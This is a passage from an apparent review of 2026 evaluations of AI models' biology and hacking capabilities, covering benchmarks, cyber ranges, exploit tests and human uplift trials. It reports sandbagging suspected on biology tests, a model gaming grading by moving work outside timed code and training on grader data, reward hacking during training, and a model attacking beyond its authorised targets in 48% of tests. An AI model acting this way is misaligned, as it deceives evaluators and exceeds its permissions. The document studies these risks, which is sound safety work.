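Some of this may come from differences in testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts Sol only about nine points above GPT-5.5 on WCB, which implies a higher score for GPT-5.5 than in SecureBio's April assessment. The choice of tasks also matters. Sol reached 82% of published performance on ReproBAIT in the same report, but OpenAI's comparison of Sol with GPT-6 Astra, on six tasks that both models attempted, gave 69% for Sol and 83% for Astra. WCB is also a short test, so a drop of six points is about six questions.

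Safety training could lower a score without producing a refusal. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which can leave out hazardous details. On a test with written answers, such a reply could miss required points and be graded as a poor answer, and correcting for refusals wouldn't fix the score. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests of GPT-6 Astra on a version that could still refuse, so safe completions may explain part of the fall on WCB. Running WCB on railfree versions of both models would show whether they do.

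Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, and he suspects that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. The scores can be explained without that, and the model's VCT score rose at the same time.

The simplest explanation is that general capability and ability in biology are separate enough that one can improve for a few months without much change in the other. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for hacking, yet two of its three scores in the prediction tasks were within 0.01 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is compatible with the strong correlations that Ren and colleagues found, because their models ranged from weak to strong, and two measures can correlate closely over a wide range even if they don't always rise together from one model to the next. General capability is therefore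 a good guide to how much biology a model will know after several generations, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the next release will score higher on a particular test.

### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

The main objection to all these scores is that answering questions is a different skill from laboratory work. A VCT question is a single exchange that already describes the problem and lists the possible causes. In the lab, a person first has to notice the problem, often from a blurred image or two conflicting results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity, because researchers choose clear figures to publish.

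*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides direct evidence for the objection. It tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given everything the scientists had at the time and had to say what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge but lacked the judgement to use it unprompted. The grading may be a little harsh, since it rewards agreement with the laboratory's decision, and another experiment might sometimes have been just as sensible.

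Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that laboratory skill is several obstacles, some of them small, though people treat it as a single large one. A beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

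If they are right, the objection is much weaker, because the skills that a model can't supply are the ones people learn fastest. But the reply is less convincing for ambitious projects, which do need expert judgement. Models seem to have a lot of that judgement on VCT but not on LabBench, probably because VCT supplies the options, while LabBench leaves the agent to think of them.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether success on a computer carries over to a real laboratory. They had o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, write programs for a robot to assemble harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on any error messages, but did not edit the programs. All three attempts worked. The model had a lower success rate in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its work there. The task was routine and came with good instructions, and the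 robot did the work that would otherwise require manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice from the models helps explain why novices in a 2025 laboratory trial did no better with them than without them. Poor hand skills may therefore not be the main reason people fail with a model's help. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

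## Tests of hacking skill and where the skill came from

Hacking happens on computers, so testers can have a model carry out real attacks on machines they control, whereas a biology test is only a proxy for laboratory work. Software can usually check whether the model got in. Hacking scores are therefore harder to dismiss than biology scores. People argue instead about why hacking scores rose so sharply in 2026.

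### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and use the weakness to read the flag. Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

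In other tests, the model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model gets a flawed copy of the software and the repair, and a program checks which of 16 abilities the exploit would give an attacker. The highest is running any code the attacker likes, and lesser abilities earn partial credit.

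ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software, including Linux, and gives no partial credit. In the standard version, some of the software's usual defences are off and the model has two hours. An AI judge checks that each exploit uses the intended flaw, and only those that do are counted. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks but used the intended flaw on 157 of them. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the larger number may be the better guide to danger.

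A cyber range is a simulated company network. The model must move from machine to machine towards a goal, which can take dozens of steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" also includes industrial control systems. In both, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that succeeds can take over a small, weakly defended network.

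AISI and OpenAI switched off safeguards when they tested the 2026 Astra models, so those scores mainly reflect hacking skill, although the models may still have had some refusal training.

### How big the jump was

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and software maintainers, so they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Red teamers had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits, and three years later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still almost never built one without help. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the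 model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

AISI's results were less dramatic. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

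In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

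The two checkpoints also confused the public debate about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that some benchmark results came from that version. Several tests used to compare the two models were also too easy to show a difference between them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind its general capabilities index, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but Mythos Preview's lead could be anywhere from moderate to huge.

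The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Epoch AI could not measure progress in finding flaws the same way, because models already do very well on the available tests. Instead, it looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the organisations began using Mythos Preview.

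That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search more will find more, even with an older model. Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

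Some evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

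Epoch AI takes the curl result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. That may be right, but so many people had checked curl that there may have been little left for even a far better model to find. Overall, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

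### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran the exploit tests without production safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds results from Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
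| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real software and devices) | 15% | 38% |

A score of 100% on ExploitBench means that the model gained full control in every case. As of May, Mythos Preview had done so for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model had for any of them in the standard test.

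The ExploitGym score looks low beside this partly because many of the software flaws in the benchmark can't give an attacker full control. Its creators told Epoch AI that about 60–70% can. If 65% can, Astra exploited around two thirds of the exploitable flaws, and Sol a little under half.

Tests that use old flaws can also overstate a model's skill, because it may have read about them during training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that were at most three months old. Scores were much lower, with Sol falling from 78.5% to 5.5%. At least some of that fall probably comes from stricter scoring rather than the loss of help from memory, because the original benchmark gives credit for partial success, whereas OpenAI describes the new results in terms of how often the model gained full control. Astra's lead on the new flaws is the better evidence of a real gain,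 and Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Cheng and colleagues had similarly tested Mythos Preview and other models on 12 flaws in cryptocurrency programs that became public after every tested model's training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12.

FrontierCyber comes closest to real hacking. It gives the model current software and hardware with no planted flaws and no predefined way in. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions weren't very accurate. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite.

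On Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion, averaging 52% to Sol's 51%. Astra averaged 100% on the other two kinds of task. A model that is good at breaking in but weaker at evasion is most dangerous on systems that nobody monitors.

Irregular also reports that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong defences. OpenAI reports that the model took control of hardened browsers in tests led by experts. Both reports may be true, since the experts may have given the model more help, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. In one of Irregular's examples, Astra broke into a common browser with a major layer of its defences switched off.

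The word affects how OpenAI classifies the model. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before the launch, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at this level, and at the launch it said that Astra was. GPT-5.6 Sol had been one level lower, at High.

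### AISI's hardest network

In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range it built to be much harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range imitates a company network whose design had gone through a security review. Its builders didn't deliberately plant any route in, so a model has no intended weakness to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2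 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled the hacking safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public product. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a head start, and it's hard to say how many runs would have succeeded without it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

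The test's biggest limitation is probably that it had no defenders, especially given Irregular's results on evasion. A security team that noticed the intruder in the first hour might have stopped the five-hour attack. But not every company has people watching its network around the clock, and many have weaker networks than this one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

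All twelve attempts succeeded, so Zero Energy is also already too easy to be useful for comparing the two Astra models or measuring their successors. Only eight months earlier, AISI's best result was 3 out of 10 on a much weaker network.

### Did anyone train the models to hack?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work on a long task without help). They say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

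Sceptics suspect that Anthropic did train Mythos Preview on hacking through reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answer. Hacking suits this method very well, because there is a huge amount of free software to practise on and checking that an exploit works is far easier than writing one. The model also has to succeed occasionally from the start, or there is nothing to reward, and by 2026 coding models were good enough for that. A company that regularly tests its models for hacking skill would already have many suitable tasks. On this view, the leap in Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from practice at hacking, while its larger pretraining run brought modest gains at everything.

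The source of hacking skill strongly affects how closely harmful ability tracks general capability. If hacking skill follows from general skill with code, any developer who builds a leading coding model will also make it good at hacking, and a general capability score should predict how good. If it comes from targeted practice, a developer could leave that practice out, and a company with a weaker model could add it fairly cheaply. A general capability score might then not reflect hacking skill at all.

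### What the evidence favors

If the hacking skill came from targeted training, hacking should have improved much more than other abilities. Exploits in the Firefox experiment rose from 2 to 181, while Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview shows only small gains over Opus 4.6 on two long virology tasks, from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94. But those virology scores didn't have much room to rise. On an open-ended programming task, speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup and Mythos Preview a 52-fold one.

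A moderate improvement in the underlying skill can also produce a large increase in working exploits. Suppose an exploit works only if the model gets 20 steps right in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36% (0.95²⁰), or roughly 30 times as often.

Anthropic's other tests fit this pattern. Its researchers ran models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause in each, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control). Opus 4.6 reached the two lowest levels many times but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached the two lowest levels far more often, and level 5 ten times. Opus 4.6 could already do the early parts of the job, so better general skill could plausibly have enabled Mythos Preview to finish it, though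 targeted practice could have had the same effect.

GPT-6 Astra offers a broader comparison, because OpenAI published many scores for it and GPT-5.6 Sol side by side.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of general tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
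| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Database migration | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 7.8% | 99.9% |

The composite score hardly moved, so anyone using it to predict hacking skill would have missed one of the largest jumps on record. Astra also made big gains on several other tasks that take many steps, some of them unrelated to security. This favors Anthropic's kind of explanation, at least for OpenAI's model, because better autonomy would help with all of these tasks, while training on hacking would be unlikely to make a model so much better at unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI may still have trained the model separately for several kinds of work, and it says that it used targeted training for professional tasks.

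"General capability" can therefore mean either a composite score, built largely from questions that leading models already answer well, or performance on long tasks in other fields. The composite score predicted hacking skill poorly in this case, and less well than performance on long tasks did. Earlier in the year, AISI similarly found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was growing at about the same rate as the length of ordinary software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the hacking trend, while adding Mythos Preview to the software data raised the software trend only slightly. This is some evidence that targeted training contributed, although both models did so well on AISI's longest tasks that exactly how far they exceeded the trend is uncertain.

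OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test of gpt-oss is the closest thing to a direct experiment. Training the model to hack made no clear difference on the hardest puzzles, which is evidence against the idea that anyone can add hacking skill to a model with enough practice. But if practice works only once a model succeeds fairly often, gpt-oss may have been too weak to benefit, and the same training might help a 2026 model much more.

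Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is only limited evidence of where the hacking skill came from. Software can check exploits automatically, and Carlini and colleagues say it can also reliably confirm the type of flaw they mostly searched for. Hacking practice should therefore have improved both skills, which weakens the argument that exploit building improved most because it can be checked automatically. Nobody has good measurements of progress in finding flaws, and the apparent difference might disappear with better ones.

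If hacking skill comes mainly from a set of practice tasks, developers of open-weight models should be able to catch up with closed models faster in hacking than in general capability. So far they seem to be slower, since open models are further behind in hacking than in general capability. This counts only slightly against the sceptics, because the estimates of the two gaps differ in date and method, and developers of open models may not have tried very hard to improve at hacking.

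A third explanation, between the other two, is that reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks teaches hacking by accident, as the commentator uberdavid argues in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*. The software that sets and grades the tasks has bugs, and a model that exploits them to get a high score without doing the work receives the same reward as one that does the work. Over many tasks, the model gets practice at finding loopholes.

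Mythos Preview found loopholes in some of Anthropic's tests. In a test of how fast a program ran, it moved the work to a part of the program that wasn't timed. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. These cases don't show that finding loopholes in training made the model good at hacking.

Results from GPT-6 Astra complicate the argument. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, although Astra was much better at hacking. A model can therefore have the skill to exploit loopholes without the tendency to look for them. This doesn't refute the explanation, because later training might have removed the tendency and left the skill, much as safety tuning lowers willingness without lowering competence.

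Most likely, general coding skill and autonomy are necessary for hacking at this level, and some practice on closely related tasks made the gains larger. Anthropic's statement is compatible with quite a lot of such practice. A model that has spent much of its training finding and repairing bugs has learned most of what it needs to find security flaws, even if no one told it to build an exploit. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with security tasks and one without, and compare how many exploits each could build. The filtering studies did this for biology with fairly small models. A hacking experiment would cost much more because the models would have to be good enough at coding to build exploits.

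## Trials with people on biology tasks

The biology and hacking tests described so far measure what a model can do alone. Uplift trials measure how much more a person can do with a model's help, by comparing people who use a model with people who don't.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The control group can use ordinary resources, such as search engines and online textbooks, and the other group can also use a model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled, though this can still happen in a small trial. Both groups do the same proxy task, a harmless or purely written stand-in for the dangerous one. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

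Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled performance. People can use the ratio to compare trials that use different scales, but it doesn't show the starting point. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 18% to 90% both give a ratio of 5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model gives people an entirely new ability. But when a task is very hard, a small control group can easily have no successes by chance.

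They also recommend a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people worked with the model or just copied its answers.

A trial with few participants can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 20% of people can do a task with the internet alone and 40% can do it with a model as well. In a trial with 10 people in each group, two people in the control group and four in the group with the model would succeed on average. But in about 22% of such trials, the group with the model would do no better than the control group. A difference is statistically significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time when the model has no effect. A common statistical test would find a significant difference in only about 13% of trials with 10 people in each group, compared with about 90% of trials with 100 in each.

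A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people for 95% power to detect it. If the trial finds no significant difference, they recommend checking whether the data rule out an effect of that size.

### Early trials by OpenAI and RAND

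OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers blind on a ten-point scale.

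Only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered sensitive questions without refusing. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with access to GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was statistically significant. Answers written with GPT-4 were also slightly more complete, perhaps only because models write at length. Red teamers who tested GPT-4 before its release had reported saving hours. This trial found no sign that the model saved time, but each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so there was little time to save.

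The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, because their version didn't refuse, or by chance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. That conclusion is a little too strong, because OpenAI also said the trial could detect only very large effects.

RAND, an American research institute, ran a smaller exercise, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams wrote plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots with its normal refusals in place. Experts scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale. According to figures quoted in the LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56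 points lower. Neither difference was significant, and the experts thought none of the plans was likely to succeed.

RAND concluded that models of that generation "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But with four to six teams in each condition, the exercise could have detected only a very large change. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the differences in both trials could have been statistically significant with many more participants. In RAND's trial, the larger of the two differences favored the teams without a chatbot.

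### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other participants also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

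Vaccaro and colleagues collected the uplift ratios from Anthropic's system cards.

| Trial | Model | Uplift ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 system card | Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Claude 4 system card | Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | No |
| Claude 4 system card | Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Claude 4 system card | Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |

The ratio for Sonnet 3.7 fell from 2.1 to 1.5 between the two trials. Anthropic may have changed the participants or the grading, but groups this small could also produce such a gap by chance. The difference between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4 was more helpful. All four ratios are well above 1, which is stronger evidence that the models helped participants.

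Plans written with the Claude 4 models also had substantially fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes that would ruin the project. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that this precaution was largely justified, but that the evidence didn't strongly support the claim that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons.

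Anthropic attributes the difference between its results and RAND's to better models. That probably explains part of it, but Anthropic had also removed the refusals. A biosecurity expert who spent two days questioning helpful-only versions for Anthropic found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but was no real improvement on Sonnet 3.7. A model can still become more useful to beginners without helping experts more.

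In later trials, biologists with doctorates had a harder task, working out how to reconstruct a virus. The ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. For 2026 models, *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports an average of 5.6 critical failures per plan with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, even with Mythos Preview.

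### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the largest gains, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of questions and programming tasks, including SecureBio's virology test, VCT. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. All the models had their ordinary safeguards.

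Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). By the simpler uplift ratio, accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The whole confidence interval is well above 1, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

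Novices with models scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for expert virologists. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that the novices had learned more virology than the experts. On most of the tests with data, the best model alone outscored novices with models. On a test of molecular biology methods, for example, models alone averaged 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. Much of the uplift therefore seems to have come from passing on the models' answers, and the novices often made good answers worse.

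Models improved novices' scores on every set of tasks except a virus-design challenge, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the scientific paper that explained the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because models would otherwise have helped people find and understand the method.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, and concludes that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because a well-designed safeguard should let through questions that aren't overtly hazardous, such as those on VCT.

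### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent marker.

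The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using models, but no instruction in biology. For each task, participants received a goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They had to work out the method themselves. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

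The models ran without safety classifiers but may still have refused some requests because of their training, so they were not necessarily helpful-only models.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

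The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Results on the separate tasks were more favorable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of many comparisons. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed basic pipetting, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step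 with models than without. These 22 results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at about 86%. The upper end of the interval is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect, so the trial provides some reassurance about these models. But it doesn't rule out every effect that could matter. If the success rate on the core tasks rose 2.62-fold from the control group's 6.6%, about 17% of novices would succeed.

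### Why written tasks show larger gains

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues used models from the same period, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between their results. Older models may partly explain why OpenAI and RAND found less uplift than later written trials did.

The choice of task probably explains much of the gap. A novice can get credit on a written test by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice correctly with real materials. A written plan can also earn points for the parts that are right, whereas one serious mistake can ruin an experiment. The models' help was easier to see when Hong and colleagues measured partial progress instead of complete success.

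Hands-on skill matters as well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. But participants succeeded at the cell task, which relies heavily on such skills, much more often than the researchers expected, even in the control group. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial of basic procedures with eight people and found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. Both results fit the argument by Jia and colleagues that beginners can learn basic manual techniques quickly.

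The models did worst at assembling DNA, a task that was as hard intellectually as it was manually. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. People with access to models asked for materials sooner than the control group did, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Inexperienced prompting is a weaker explanation, because people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more did no better at the cell task. Better prompting might still have helped. Struggling participants may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped the model diagnose it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough biology to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question, and four hours of training in how to use a chatbot would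 not fix that.

### What the 2025 result implies for 2026 models

As of late 2026, the models in these trials are more than a year old. GPT-5 came out when the laboratory trial was well under way, and developers have released several generations of models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The control group's result should stay relevant for longer than the models' result. Only about 7% of novices could complete this work in eight weeks with the internet, a stocked laboratory and no teacher, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to raise that rate.

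Improvement is most likely on the DNA task, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back. It is less clear whether novices would then finish the whole sequence of tasks, because they would still have to produce the virus, and even the best 2026 agents often choose the wrong next experiment.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters who knew the 2025 result what a repeat would find. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure would be almost no improvement on the internet alone. A repeat of the trial would be much better evidence than these forecasts.

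Running such trials for every new model is impractical because each can take months to plan, run and analyse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating uplift from benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks. There are currently too few comparable trials to fit a reliable formula for this, and Hong and colleagues' result shows that a high benchmark score can badly overstate practical help.

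Trials with novices may also detect a risk only after models have begun to help more skilled people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models will help people with partial expertise before they help beginners, because someone with most of the skills needs help with only one or two obstacles. A commenter replied that novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so there are probably more dangerous people among them. Both points can be true, because the group with more potential misusers need not be the first to benefit. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of models with experienced biologists.

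### What misuse of a real product shows

Trials assign tasks to volunteers, so they can't show who wants this kind of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some evidence of this in five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons.

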